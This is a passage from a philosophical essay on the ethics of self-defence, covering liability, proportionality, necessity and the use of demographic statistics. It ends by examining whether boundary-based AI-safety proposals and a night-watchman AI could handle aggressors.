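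Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2019) argues that killing an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely the killer thought it was that the victim was innocent. If this is right, a guard who kills a harmless person on a 9 per cent chance of an attack wrongs him more seriously than one who was 90 per cent sure. The value of w in the formula would then depend on the probability of an attack, and killing people on weak evidence would be even harder to justify than the formula suggests.

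### Whether a defender may use demographic statistics

If only probability mattered, defenders would have a reason to use any statistic that improved their estimate, including statistics about race. Bolinger tests this with a case adapted from Jody Armour. One night, a woman is withdrawing cash from a machine in a motel lobby. She knows that muggings in this neighbourhood happen mostly at cash machines and that Black men are statistically the most likely to commit them. A Black man called Avon hurries in out of the rain and reaches into his coat. She thinks he is pulling out a gun and uses her taser on him, but he was reaching for his wallet.

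Suppose that in the invented example, attackers make up 2 in 1,000 of one group and 1 in 1,000 of another. When the detector flags someone from the first group, the probability that he is an attacker is about 17 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the second group. Five out of six people it flags in the first group are therefore still harmless. But if two detectors flag him, the probability rises to 95 per cent. This is above the threshold for w = 10, while the same two readings leave a member of the second group just below it. The guard would be permitted to kill the first man but not the second, although both had behaved in the same way.

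Bolinger's main objection is that people in Avon's position can't avoid looking suspicious without unreasonable sacrifice. Avon would have to stay away from cash machines in his own neighbourhood and, by the same reasoning, from many other public places. Nobody can demand that he stop looking Black or give up his culture, and he can't use the machine without reaching for his wallet. So he has given no signal that could make him lose his right, and the woman wrongs him even if her belief was rational.

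Bolinger adds that when a group commits more muggings, this is often because past injustice has left it poorer. It would be unfair to use the effects of that injustice to justify burdening the same people further. There is also reason to distrust the defender's estimate, because in several studies that Bolinger cites, people more often mistook someone in a picture for a threat if he was Black.

A critic could reply that ignoring an accurate statistic also imposes a risk on the defender. Bolinger would have to answer that fairness determines who should bear the risk, and that a group that already suffers from injustice should not bear more of the risk. This is plausible when the statistic makes only a small difference, as it does after one alarm in the example, but harder to accept if the statistic would make a large difference to the defender's chance of survival.

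The parking garage raises a further problem because Dodge's fear also depends partly on a statistic. She knows that the strangers who assault women in such places are mostly men, and she might not have been afraid if a woman had followed her to her car. Aston can't avoid being a man any more than Avon can avoid being Black. Bolinger can reply that Aston can avoid following someone, and that waiting a minute burdens him much less than giving up cash machines would burden Avon. But if Aston were also Black, people might feel threatened by him much more often, and he might have to wait, slow down or cross the road many times a day. Whether that is an undue burden depends on how often other people are afraid of him, so one man might lose his protection by walking through the garage while another man who did the same would keep it.

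## How much force liability permits

Even a person who has clearly lost protection against some force has not lost it against all force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can defend herself only with a flamethrower, which would kill Angela. Angela is to blame and the slap would be unjust, but Victoria obviously may not use the flamethrower.

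McMahan argues that killing Angela would violate her rights, because people are liable only to proportionate harm and anyone who inflicts more wrongs them. In his example, a woman can stop a man from maliciously pinching her only by killing him. If the man had made himself liable to any amount of harm, killing him would not violate his rights, but nobody forfeits the right to life by threatening a pinch.

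McMahan also thinks that people are liable to harm only when it serves a purpose. In another of his cases, a murderer is holding down a lever that will send a trolley into a trapped woman. He has strapped himself to the lever, so she can give him a painful electric shock but cannot make him let go. McMahan asks us to suppose that the murderer doesn't deserve the shock and that it would neither deter anyone nor affirm her dignity, so it would do no good. McMahan thinks the murderer is not liable to the shock, because in his view liability is about who should bear a harm that someone has to bear.

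Some people will find these suppositions hard to make. Daniel Statman describes a man surrounded by killers who can shoot one or two of them before the rest shoot him, and thinks it absurd to tell him to submit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Statman and Frowe hold that such a man can still defend his honour or moral status. In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* (2015), Steinhoff argues that defending oneself means resisting an attack, whether or not the resistance can succeed, so a woman who scratches a rapist is justified even if she knows she can't stop him. McMahan can agree about her, because he allows that an attacker may be liable to harm that affirms his victim's status. The disagreement is about harm that achieves nothing at all, which is rare in practice.

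The purpose of the force may also affect how much of it an attacker is liable to. The woman in the alley, whose falling body would block a sniper's window, might be liable to be killed to stop her own attack, but only to some lesser harm if someone uses her as a barricade.

### Harm to attackers and harm to bystanders

Suppose Andy attacks Victor, who can defend himself only with a grenade that will injure both Andy and a bystander, Billy. Victor needs a separate justification for each injury, because Andy is liable to some harm and Billy is not. McMahan calls the limit on harm to Andy narrow proportionality, and it depends on how much harm Andy is liable to. The limit on harm to Billy is wide proportionality, which depends on whether the good Victor achieves is great enough to justify infringing Billy's right not to be harmed.

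The limit is much higher for Andy than for Billy. If Andy is going to break Victor's leg, Victor may probably break both of Andy's. But Victor may not break Billy's leg to save his own, and he might have to accept the injury if the grenade would do Billy anything worse than a bruise. Throwing the grenade has to be proportionate in both senses, so it can be impermissible because of the harm to Billy even when the harm to Andy is well within the limit. Any harm to Andy beyond his liability would also need a lesser-evil justification, as in Bazargan's combined justification for killing the careful driver.

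It is not always clear which goods count in favour of defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Amanda attacks Valerie, who is about to save a man's life. The attack will only break Valerie's finger, but that will stop her from saving him. Valerie seems to be permitted to harm Amanda more than if only her finger were at stake. Whether she may kill Amanda depends partly on whether stopping a rescue makes a person liable to as much harm as killing someone does.

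### Culpability or the right under threat

Limiting a defender to the amount of harm the attacker threatens would be too strict, since most people think a woman may kill to avoid rape or being paralysed from the neck down. Such a limit would also ignore differences between attackers who threaten the same harm. *Proportionality in Defensive Harm* (Quong 2013) describes two cases in which Albert is about to send rocks down a hill and break Betty's leg. In the first, he is out for a walk and has carelessly missed a warning sign. In the second, he is taking revenge because she refused to go on a date with him. A passer-by can stop him only by tackling him to the ground, and it seems permissible to hurt him more in the second case.

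McMahan, Bazargan and Rodin hold that a person's culpability affects how much harm they are liable to. On this view, Albert is liable to more harm when he wants revenge because he is more to blame, and an attacker with a partial excuse, such as duress, is liable to less. Quong thinks the limit depends instead on the stringency of the threatened right, meaning how hard it is to justify infringing it. A right is more stringent if losing what it protects would be a greater harm, and some rights matter partly because they express a person's equal status. Stringency also depends on how the attacker would inflict the harm. Betty's right not to have her leg broken on purpose is more stringent than her right not to have it broken carelessly, so Quong can distinguish the two cases without comparing how much Albert is to blame in each.

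Quong also explains why a defender may do more harm than the attacker threatens. The attacker would both harm and wrong the defender, whereas she would only harm him. Limiting her to equal harm would therefore limit her to something less serious than what he is doing to her. Quong doubts that anyone can say exactly how much more harm she may do.

The two views give different answers when attackers have excuses. Suppose Albert, acting under some duress, threatens to break Betty's arm, a harm of 30 units. She could inflict up to 90 units on him if he were fully responsible, but his duress lowers the limit to 80. If the only force that will stop him does 90, Betty must let him break her arm so that he doesn't suffer 10 units more than he is liable to. Quong finds this perverse. He adds that the victim of a violent attack is usually under duress too, and it seems unfair to count the attacker's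 duress and ignore hers.

McMahan can reply, as he does about the careful driver, that Albert is liable to the full 90 because nobody can divide the harm. But then Albert's excuse makes no difference, although McMahan's view was supposed to explain why excuses matter. McMahan has also said that someone in Albert's position may be owed compensation for the part beyond his fair share, but Quong does not see how someone can be owed compensation for a harm to which he was liable.

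These are good objections to letting a mild excuse decide whether a victim may defend herself, but they are less persuasive when the difference in culpability is large. On Quong's view, the mistaken homeowner seems liable to as much harm as the enemy who comes to murder the twin. Quong could accept this and still say the twin should try harder to spare the homeowner than to spare the enemy. Culpability would then affect which means of defence the twin should choose, but not the maximum harm the twin may inflict.

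The views also differ on how to measure what the defender gains. McMahan imagines a woman with one bullet who is being pursued by two murderers. If she shoots the first, the second will kill her a moment later. McMahan thinks shooting the first would be disproportionate, because it would take the whole of his remaining life to extend hers by a moment. He compares the first murderer with a man who wrongly believes that his victim has haemophilia and that a pinch will kill her. That man is at least as wicked as the murderer and would do slightly more harm, yet his victim plainly may not kill him to avoid being pinched.

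But the murderer, unlike the pincher, is going to kill the victim. If proportionality depends on the right under threat, this difference is decisive. McMahan quotes Frowe as saying that a victim may kill a culpable attacker even if she is certain to die of an illness the next day. Frowe's verdict is easier to accept, because if the limit on defensive force depended on how many days the victim stood to lose, dying people would have hardly any protection against murderers, much as Vallentyne's conditions give an old man less protection than a young one.

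### Many attackers

It is hard to say how many murderers an innocent person may kill to save her own life. Frances Kamm holds that we should compare the wrong a defender avoids with what she does to each wrongdoer separately. On her view, if killing each one is proportionate, killing all of them is too, however many there are.

Quong accepts this for fully responsible attackers. He imagines 1,000 people each pressing a button. Together, the presses will kill you unless you press a button that kills all 1,000 people. He thinks each of them is liable to be killed, and uses the case to reject a principle he constructs on his opponents' behalf, that we should minimise total harm after discounting harm to responsible people.

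His numbers show why a single discount on attackers' deaths does not work. He counts a broken finger as 10 units of harm and a death as 1,000. You may not kill an attacker to save your finger, so the attacker's death must count for more than 10 units, or a hundredth of its full weight. But if you may kill 1,000 attackers to save your life, their deaths together must count for less than 1,000 units, so each must count for less than one unit, or a thousandth of its full weight.

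Many people find it hard to believe that there is no limit on how many attackers a defender may kill, especially if the attackers are only partly to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of setting one. Kerah Gordon-Solmon denies that each attacker is liable, and McMahan has proposed a separate proportionality constraint for such cases. David Rodin and Patrick Tomlin hold that the badness of killing can outweigh the liability justification. On their view, each attacker may lack a right against being killed, but a death is still bad when it wrongs nobody, and enough such deaths can make the defence impermissible. Tomlin takes this approach in his book *Violence in Proportion* (2025).

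This proposal keeps Kamm's one-at-a-time comparison as an account of what each attacker is liable to, but bases the limit on killing attackers on something other than liability. Quong leaves room for a similar view, since he thinks any limit on killing responsible attackers would come from impersonal reasons. The drawback is that an innocent person may have to die for the sake of people who are murdering her, even though none of them could complain if she killed them. It is also unclear why the limit should be lower for less culpable attackers if it depends on how bad a death is. One could reply that a less culpable person's death is worse, but this would bring back the appeal to culpability that Quong wanted to avoid.

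### Choosing the least costly defence

Killing a would-be murderer is proportionate, but it is still wrong if breaking his arm would work just as well, because defensive force must also be necessary. This necessity requirement can't be a duty to use the least harmful means, though people often describe it that way. Suppose a man can save himself from a culpable attacker either by pushing the attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm. He may push the attacker, even though a broken leg is worse than a broken arm.

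Seth Lazar and McMahan solve this problem as Oliver would, by discounting harm to people who are liable to it. The defender first rules out any disproportionate options. For each remaining option, she multiplies each person's expected harm by a weight, which is lower for people who are liable. She then adds the risk she would still face, and chooses the option with the lowest total.

Suppose a gunman is trying to murder a woman. She can shoot him dead, shoot him in the leg, or slam a steel door that will crush a bystander's hand. Either shot will hit him, but he may still fire before he falls. Count a death as 100 units of harm, a wounded leg as 20 and a crushed hand as 15, and assume that all three options are proportionate. Harm to the gunman has a weight of 0.1, harm to the woman 1, and harm to the bystander 2, because the woman would be inflicting it on someone who isn't liable. All these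 numbers are invented.

| Option | Weighted harm to gunman | Weighted harm to bystander | Her remaining risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill him | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 0 | 5% of 100 = 5 | 15 |
| Shoot him in the leg | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 0 | 20% of 100 = 20 | 22 |
| Slam the door | 0 | 15 × 2 = 30 | 5% of 100 = 5 | 35 |

The defender may kill the attacker, although shooting him in the leg would do much less harm and would probably save her. If the attacker were someone like the mistaken homeowner, the weight might be 0.5. Killing the attacker would then total 55 and a shot to the leg 30, so the defender would have to aim for the leg and accept a greater risk.

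On the traditional view of necessity, a defender need only consider milder means that are at least as likely to work. McMahan rejects this. Suppose ten murderers are about to kill 100 people. You can kill all ten, with a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone, or kill one of them in a way that is certain to save everyone but also kills two bystanders. He thinks you should kill the ten, even though that is less likely to work. The weights in the table give the same result. The ten murderers' deaths count as a tenth each, which adds up to one, and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 people adds another, for a total of two. The alternative totals 4.1, because the two bystanders' deaths count double and the one murderer's death adds 0.1.

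McMahan compares options in pairs rather than adding up totals. He treats the less harmful option as what will happen anyway, and asks whether the extra harm from the more harmful one would be proportionate to what it prevents. The woman would ask whether she may do the gunman another 80 units of harm to cut her risk of death from 20 per cent to 5. McMahan admits that this method can go wrong with three or more options, since A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Adding up totals can't produce this result, but only because it gives each harm the same weight in every comparison.

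The calculation also has to exclude the option of surrendering, so it can help the victim choose how to defend herself but not whether to. With these weights, the harm of killing eleven murderers would total at least 110 units, more than the 100 she would lose by dying, but most people don't think she must therefore let them kill her. Using the weights also requires her to know who the attacker is, which is a separate source of uncertainty.

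### The gunman and the hidden parachute

Unnecessary force may be wrong without wronging the attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case of Frowe's in which a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. She has a gun, but she could also jump to safety at little risk, using a parachute he doesn't know about. If she shoots him dead instead, does she wrong him?

Internalists think he does, because they take necessity to be part of liability, so nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm. McMahan supports this with the case of a woman who has one bullet and is facing a man with a meat cleaver. Shooting him in one leg would stop him, but she waits until one leg is behind the other so that the bullet will go through both. She would clearly have wronged him if she had stopped him with one bullet and then fired another into his other leg, and McMahan sees no important difference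 between that and what she does.

A problem for internalism is that it seems to let the gunman fight back. If he is not liable to be shot, his victim would wrong him by shooting him, so perhaps he may kill her first. McMahan answers that a person can be liable in relation to some people and not others. The gunman is not liable in relation to his victim, because she can avoid all harm by jumping. But if a third party could save him only by killing her, one of them has to die, and it should be the gunman because he is more responsible for the situation. For the same reason, he may not kill her himself. McMahan thinks he may knock the gun out of her hand, even if this injures her, provided that it also ends his own attack. If she wounds him, he may also claim some compensation, but not the full amount.

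These results are sensible, but it isn't clear that McMahan can explain them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the victim's choice to shoot when she could jump makes harm unavoidable. The gunman is more to blame than she is, but that doesn't make him more responsible for the danger he is now in.

Externalists hold that the gunman's liability depends on what he has done, not on his victim's other options. If she has another way to protect herself, she shouldn't shoot him, but she does not wrong him if she does, and he may not fight back. This view is plausible when applied to murderers, but much less so when applied to people who have made an honest mistake. If the innocent twin could step out of the mistaken homeowner's line of fire but kills her instead, she surely has a complaint against him.

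Steinhoff avoids this problem by arguing that innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against necessary force, whereas culpable ones also forfeit some rights against unnecessary force. If you shoot a would-be murderer when a taser would have stopped him, and he protests as he dies, Steinhoff thinks a fair reply is "Look who's talking." Steinhoff still considers the shooting unjustified, because defenders must take precautions to avoid harming innocent people unnecessarily. This seems to explain too little. If the victim on the cliff has no doubt that the gunman is a murderer and nobody else is near, the need to protect innocent people gives her little reason to jump.

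Frowe takes a middle position, holding that people can be liable to harm that would avert the threat they pose and is proportionate to it, even if a milder means is available. The gunman is therefore liable to be killed, but a poisoner whose victim has already swallowed a fatal dose is not, because killing him can no longer save anyone. This gives liability a defensive purpose without letting the gunman fight back. But like ordinary externalism, Frowe's view has difficulty with the homeowner, since killing her would also be a proportionate means of averting the threat. If the twin shoots her when he could step aside, he acts wrongly on this view but doesn't wrong her in particular.

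Joanna Firth and Quong think an attacker forfeits his usual right against harm but keeps a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others can avoid harming him without much risk or hardship to themselves. This right is based on urgent need, and nobody can forfeit it. The victim with the parachute violates it if she shoots, so the attacker has a complaint against her. She wouldn't violate it if her only other way to escape were a dangerous climb.

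One problem is that the right treats all attackers alike. McMahan reports that Firth and Quong criticise internalists for being unable to explain why it is worse to kill a drugged attacker unnecessarily than a malicious one. He replies that when two people suffer the same harm without being liable to it, one can still be wronged more than the other. Firth and Quong may need a similar reply, because a malicious attacker needs his life as urgently as a drugged one does. It also seems odd to base the gunman's complaint on a duty to help people in need, when the victim shot him rather than failing to help him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Clark criticised the account in 2023.

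Steinhoff's distinction between culpable and innocent attackers probably fits most people's reactions best, even if his explanation of why unnecessary force is wrong is incomplete. The homeowner's complaint is much clearer than the gunman's, and a theory that gives them the same complaint, or gives neither of them one, has to explain why they seem to differ.

### Defenders with more options

A defender only has to consider means that are available to her. An expert's ability to knock the gunman out with a karate chop doesn't make shooting him unnecessary for someone who has never learned karate. A hidden trapdoor also doesn't matter if she has no reason to think it is there. But shooting may well be unnecessary for the expert, or for someone who knows about the trapdoor.

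The same requirement is therefore stricter in practice for people who are more skilled or better equipped. In the example with three options, suppose the woman is such a good shot that wounding the gunman's leg would leave her with only a 10 per cent risk of death. That option now totals 12, less than the 15 for killing him, so she may no longer kill him. Body armour could have the same effect, because she has less reason to choose the more certain but deadlier option if his bullet would do her less harm. If the armour reduced that harm from 100 units to 30, her original leg shot would total 8 and killing him 11.5.

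A defender may also have to choose whom to save. Suppose there is time to save only Alice or Vicky. Saving Alice requires killing her attacker, but a loud noise would frighten Vicky's attacker away. The defender must kill to save Alice, but can save a life without killing. Kieran Oberman argues that necessity also requires us to compare ways of achieving equally good ends. If he is right, the defender should save Vicky, although someone who could help only Alice might be permitted to kill.

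This gives defenders an incentive to have fewer options. Suppose a victim could stop a murderer with her taser but destroys it, and must then kill him or die. Daniel Schwartz suggests that her force would be excessive but could still be justified as the lesser evil, because it achieves something valuable while the murderer's violence would achieve nothing. In *Necessity Over Time* (2025), Jonas Haeg objects that third parties have no more reason to save someone from pointless violence than from excessive violence. He adds that the victim may kill several murderers after destroying her taser, though killing several people to save only her own life can't be the lesser evil.

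According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haeg distinguishes two standards of necessity. The ahistorical standard covers only the options a defender has now, while the historical standard also covers milder ones she gave up earlier. He thinks the ahistorical standard applies to defence against culpable attackers and the historical standard to defence against people who are not culpable. So on his view, the victim who destroyed her taser may shoot the murderer. If a deluded man were attacking her instead, her earlier choice would make killing him harder to justify but would not rule it out.

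This seems fair to the deluded man, who should not have to die because his victim threw away a safe way of stopping him. It is less clear how far back to look. Few people would say that she had to carry a taser every day in case she met him, and the case against her weakens as keeping milder means available becomes more burdensome. Organisations that expect to use force can plan for it more easily than private people. If a police force knows that its officers will often deal with deluded people but gives them only guns, that decision counts against it under Haeg's historical standard when an officer later has no other way to stop a deluded person.

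## What boundary-based AI proposals say about aggressors

People who build an AI system to keep the peace have to decide in advance what it may do to an attacker. Some writers on AI safety have proposed that such systems should protect people's boundaries. Andrew Critch worked out what a boundary is, David Dalrymple ("davidad") made the idea part of a plan for safe AI, and Chris Lakin collected and explained what others had written. They mainly wanted to protect people from dangerous AI, and they discuss human attackers only in brief remarks, mostly on social media and in comment threads.

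### Boundaries as causal separations

Critch uses "boundary" to mean the approximate causal separation of two regions, in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples, which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. He adds that not every constraint or social norm is a boundary in this sense.

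Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a formal version. He divides the world at each moment t into four parts. For a person, these are roughly:

- V, her "viscera", meaning everything inside her, including her thoughts
- P, the passive part of her boundary, such as her eyes and ears, through which the world affects her
- A, the active part of her boundary, such as her hands and voice, through which she affects the world
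- E, her environment, meaning everything else

The two parts of the boundary together form a Markov blanket. In a perfect one, the outside affects the inside only through the blanket, and the inside affects the outside only through it too. No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how much influence gets past it. He calls the inward leak infiltration:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

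Here I is mutual information, or how much learning one thing tells us about another, and Agg combines the results for all moments, for instance by averaging them. Suppose we already know the present state of a person's insides, actions and senses. Infiltration is how much better we could predict her next thoughts and actions if we also knew the state of her surroundings. Exfiltration is the leak of information from her insides to the outside, as when someone reads her mind without her expressing anything.

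In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin gives the example of a light that shines into your eyes, which then send signals to your brain. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the light is red or green. Once we know what your eyes have registered, knowing the light's colour doesn't help us predict what your brain will do, so infiltration is zero. Now suppose the coin toss decides whether a hidden device sends a current straight into your brain. Your senses carry no information about the result, but we need it to predict what your brain will do, so infiltration is one bit, the information in one coin toss.

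Infiltration does not measure harm. If the coin decided whether you got a lethal injection, infiltration would also be one bit. If everyone were certain that you would get the injection, infiltration would be zero, because learning about the needle would give us no new information. Dalrymple later suggested a test that avoids the second problem, in a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). The test compares a model of a person in which the world influences her only through the usual channels with one that allows influence by any route. An action pierces her boundary if it makes the first model predict worse relative to the second, as an injection does even when everyone is certain it will happen.

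None of these definitions depends on who attacked whom. When an attacker stabs his victim and is shot to stop him, the knife and the bullet each enter a person by a route that person does not control, so both cross a boundary. Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket, so he would call both of them violations. Thomson and McMahan use the word in a sense that usually covers only the knife.

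Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. He describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey able to "decide" whether to do the same, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because it happens according to Bailey's own decision rule. This test would not help a defender, because the jealous attacker has decided to kill, and anyone who stops him by force acts against his decision.

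### A minimal morality for early AI systems

Dalrymple hoped that boundaries could provide a minimal morality for the first very powerful AI systems, and Lakin (2023) explains why in *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality*. It seems very hard to give an AI system a full understanding of human values, but it may need only enough of them to keep people safe while we work out the rest. Boundaries look suitable because they seem to explain what is wrong with many harmful acts, and it may be possible to define them in a form a computer can use.

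In December 2022 Dalrymple called the underlying claim the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". The hypothesis is that people can understand, and could feasibly keep near zero, a set of features of the world's future, each with a value of zero or less. If all of them stayed near zero, humanity would very probably be safe from extinction and similar catastrophes. Dalrymple thought some property based on boundaries might do this, while demanding much less than everything an idealised humanity would endorse.

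A morality of this kind would leave out a lot. According to an April 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan quoted by Lakin, the system probably could not ensure that people don't die of cancer, because cancer grows inside the Markov blanket, but it could ensure that they don't die of violence or pandemics. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple agrees that boundaries would not cover all of safety and that clean air and water, for example, would need separate requirements.

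An AI system that only had to avoid piercing boundaries could comply by doing nothing. Dalrymple says that someone who withholds a cure from a dying person definitely does not pierce that person's boundary. Presumably, a system that watches a murder without intervening does not pierce the victim's boundary either. Attackers would then pose no problem for the theory, but the system would not have to help their victims. One commenter on Lakin's 2024 post asked for a way to help protect people against anyone who violates boundaries.

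Dalrymple also said in January 2023 that his favourite goal for an AI system was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". A reply under *My current research questions for membranes/boundaries* points out that defending boundaries is a stronger aim than trying not to violate them. It is also harder to reconcile with respect for everyone's boundaries, because the system may have to act against people who threaten the boundaries of others.

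Dalrymple's comment on the 2024 post suggests which defensive measures would cross an attacker's boundary. Ordinary speech would not, so the system could always shout a warning. But he thinks enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably crosses their boundary, because people can normally walk to nearby streets. Locking an attacker in a room would then probably cross his boundary too, even if he were unharmed, so the system would need to justify an arrest as well as a shooting.

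Dalrymple thinks destroying all of someone's food sources almost surely does not pierce their boundary. On this view, a raider could kill everyone in a village by burning its harvest before winter without piercing anybody's boundary, whereas a villager who tackled him would probably pierce his. Lakin suggests boundaries might extend to property, which would make the burning a violation. Dalrymple would instead give the AI system separate goals, such as providing food. That might save the villagers, but it would not explain why they may tackle the raider and he may not tackle them.

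### Dalrymple's night watchman

Dalrymple made his most definite proposal about enforcement in August 2022. He wrote that once the period of greatest danger from AI is over, there ought to be a "night watchman", a single dominant AI system that gives its citizens a baseline level of security and does nothing else. The name comes from Robert Nozick's minimal state. The citizens might include AI systems as well as people. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would prevent them from going to war. Dalrymple acknowledged that this arrangement would depend entirely on the watchman never failing.

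He also gave the watchman a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes. Let bᵢ be the extent to which citizen i's boundaries are violated, and rᵢ the extent to which the citizen falls short of baseline access to natural resources. Both are zero if all is well and negative otherwise. One way to write his rule is

U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ).

The watchman tries to make U as high as possible, so it works to improve the position of whoever is worst off.

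Suppose the jealous attacker is about to kill his victim. A death counts as −100, a broken arm as −10 and a broken finger as −1. Assume also that everyone has enough resources and that no one else's boundaries are at risk. The numbers are invented, but the results do not depend on their exact values.

| What the watchman does | Victim | Attacker | Bystander | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
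| Kills the attacker | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Breaks the attacker's arm | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Saves the victim by breaking a bystander's finger | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the watchman can save the victim only by killing the attacker, the rule gives it no reason to do so. The same holds if the attacker is about to kill five people, because the rule counts only the worst-off citizen. If the watchman can instead save the victim by breaking either the attacker's arm or a bystander's finger, it will break the finger. Almost everyone would say it should break the attacker's arm, as Oliver argued about a similar choice.

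These results assume that force against an attacker counts as a violation of his boundaries. Dalrymple could avoid them by denying this, but he would then need a way to tell when people have lost their protection. His writing from February 2023 suggests instead that aggressors keep their protection. He thought that a night watchman that can credibly threaten force is necessary if new and powerful AIs with alien minds may arise, although perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors".

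A credible threat of force is hard to combine with complete protection for aggressors. Attackers who knew that the watchman would never cross their boundaries could ignore the threat, unless the watchman could stop them some other way. Perhaps Dalrymple meant only that the watchman should protect aggressors from revenge and excessive force. Most theories of liability include that protection. But the remark is short and qualified by "perhaps", and it could mean either complete protection or this narrower kind.

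Lakin disagrees with giving an AI system the task of minimising boundary violations. He does not explain why in the 2023 post, but promises an alternative. In *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), he observes that for a cat to be stabbed by a sword, there has to be a sword, it has to meet the cat, and the cat has to fail to defend itself. One can therefore protect boundaries by reducing threats, keeping them away from potential victims, or making potential victims better at defending themselves. Lakin is especially interested in the last of these, through means such as encryption, better vaccines and AI assistants that filter out manipulation.

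Much of this avoids the problem of aggressors, since a vaccine protects one person without doing anything to another. But one of Lakin's ways of keeping threats away is to commit in advance to retribution. This deters people only if they expect the retribution to happen, and retribution usually means crossing the boundary of someone who is no longer attacking. McMahan would say that this person is not liable to the harm unless it still serves some purpose. A commenter also worried that people will use their defences to strike inside other people's boundaries, as they have with nearly all weapons. Lakin shares this worry and replies that encryption is an exception, but he is unsure whether any physical defence is.

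### The surgeon's knife and Hitler in 1940

The comments on Lakin's compilation contain the most direct discussion of whether violating a boundary can be right. One commenter argues that no simple moral rule follows from the idea of boundaries, and gives three examples. A surgeon who cuts into a patient acts ethically. If an AI system ran the whole economy until people could no longer manage without it, and then stopped, they would die even though it had respected their boundaries. Killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right from the perspective of most people and countries.

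Lakin answers that there is no conflict in the surgeon's case if the patient has consented, though he says consent does not always cancel a violation. In the second example, he suggests that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. He finds the Hitler example harder, and says the theory might also need a rule like "minimize net boundary violations". But he thinks this comes very close to utilitarianism, which he dislikes, and he wonders whether there is another way.

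A theory of liability is another way to handle aggressors. On McMahan's account, for example, Hitler was responsible for an enormous number of unjust threats, even though other people carried them out. Killing him to avert those threats would therefore not have wronged him, and nobody would have to weigh his death against the deaths it prevented as if he were innocent.

The jealous attacker is a better test than Hitler of whether boundary theories need such an account. Killing Hitler might have saved so many people that almost any theory that counts violations would permit it, and so would a lesser-evil justification. Killing the jealous attacker prevents only one death, so it does not reduce net violations.

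In his 2024 dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple also imagines a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries might stop the surgeon, and the patient and surgeon could do nothing about it. Dalrymple thinks the solution is "boundary protocols", rules by which people can permit others to cross their boundaries. He attributes this idea to Critch and considers it better than his own version of boundaries, but at the time he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

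Consent justifies the surgeon's cut, but it can't justify shooting the jealous attacker, because he hasn't agreed to be shot. His attack doesn't count as consent, even if he knows that victims are allowed to defend themselves. A patient can withdraw her consent on the way to the operating theatre by saying so, but an attacker can't recover his protection by saying "I do not consent" while he goes on stabbing. Consent also can't justify force against a man who attacks under a psychotic delusion, since he may be incapable of giving it.

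Still, a system that could recognise consent would already have one rule under which a person's actions change what others may do to him. Ferzan and Jørgensen both compare attacking someone with giving consent, so designers could try to add a similar rule for attacks. It would be harder to write, because people usually say when they consent, but a system would have to judge for itself whether someone is attacking and whether the attack is unjust.

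### Destroying an invader's weapons

Eric Neyman independently arrived at a similar proposal. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), he suggests that the leading powers jointly build a superintelligent AI system to keep the peace between countries. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival systems that could overpower it, but leave individual murders to ordinary governments. Neyman assumes that people will by then know how to make such a system do what they intend.

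Neyman's example is a Russian invasion of Poland. The night watchman would notice the preparations and tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. Neyman thinks it would be rational for Russia to give up at that point. If it did not, the night watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anybody.

This is an attractive answer to the problem of aggressors. A tank has no right against destruction. Even if its owners have a right that others leave it alone, it is much easier to believe that an invader loses his right to his tanks than his right to life. The plan also meets the necessity requirement if the system could stop an army without hurting the soldiers.

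But the plan does not cover cases in which the system cannot separate the weapon from the person. Destroying a bomber in flight will probably kill its crew. A terrorist who infected himself with a dangerous virus and set off for an airport would be using his own body as the weapon. Even locking him up would probably cross his boundary by Dalrymple's test. Neyman does not say what the night watchman should do if it can save the victims only by injuring the attacker, which is the case theories of liability are meant to address.

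Several commenters on Neyman's post object that a global system with a monopoly on violence would be dangerously close to global authoritarianism, or that major powers would never give up the option of invading. Another asks how the system could tell who the aggressor is. Even within one country, it is hard to say whether trespassing or squatting counts as starting violence. The commenter also asks what the system should do if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. If a state begins to murder a regional ethnic group and the group tries to secede, the commenter asks whether the system would intervene or let other countries do so.

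The last question is the most serious for a system that protects borders. A foreign army that crosses the border to stop the killing looks like an invader, while the government committing the murders has not crossed any border. Neyman lists genocide among the catastrophes that the night watchman should prevent. To decide whether to stop the foreign army, though, the night watchman would have to determine which side poses an unjust threat, and it can't do that reliably from national borders or from who used force first.

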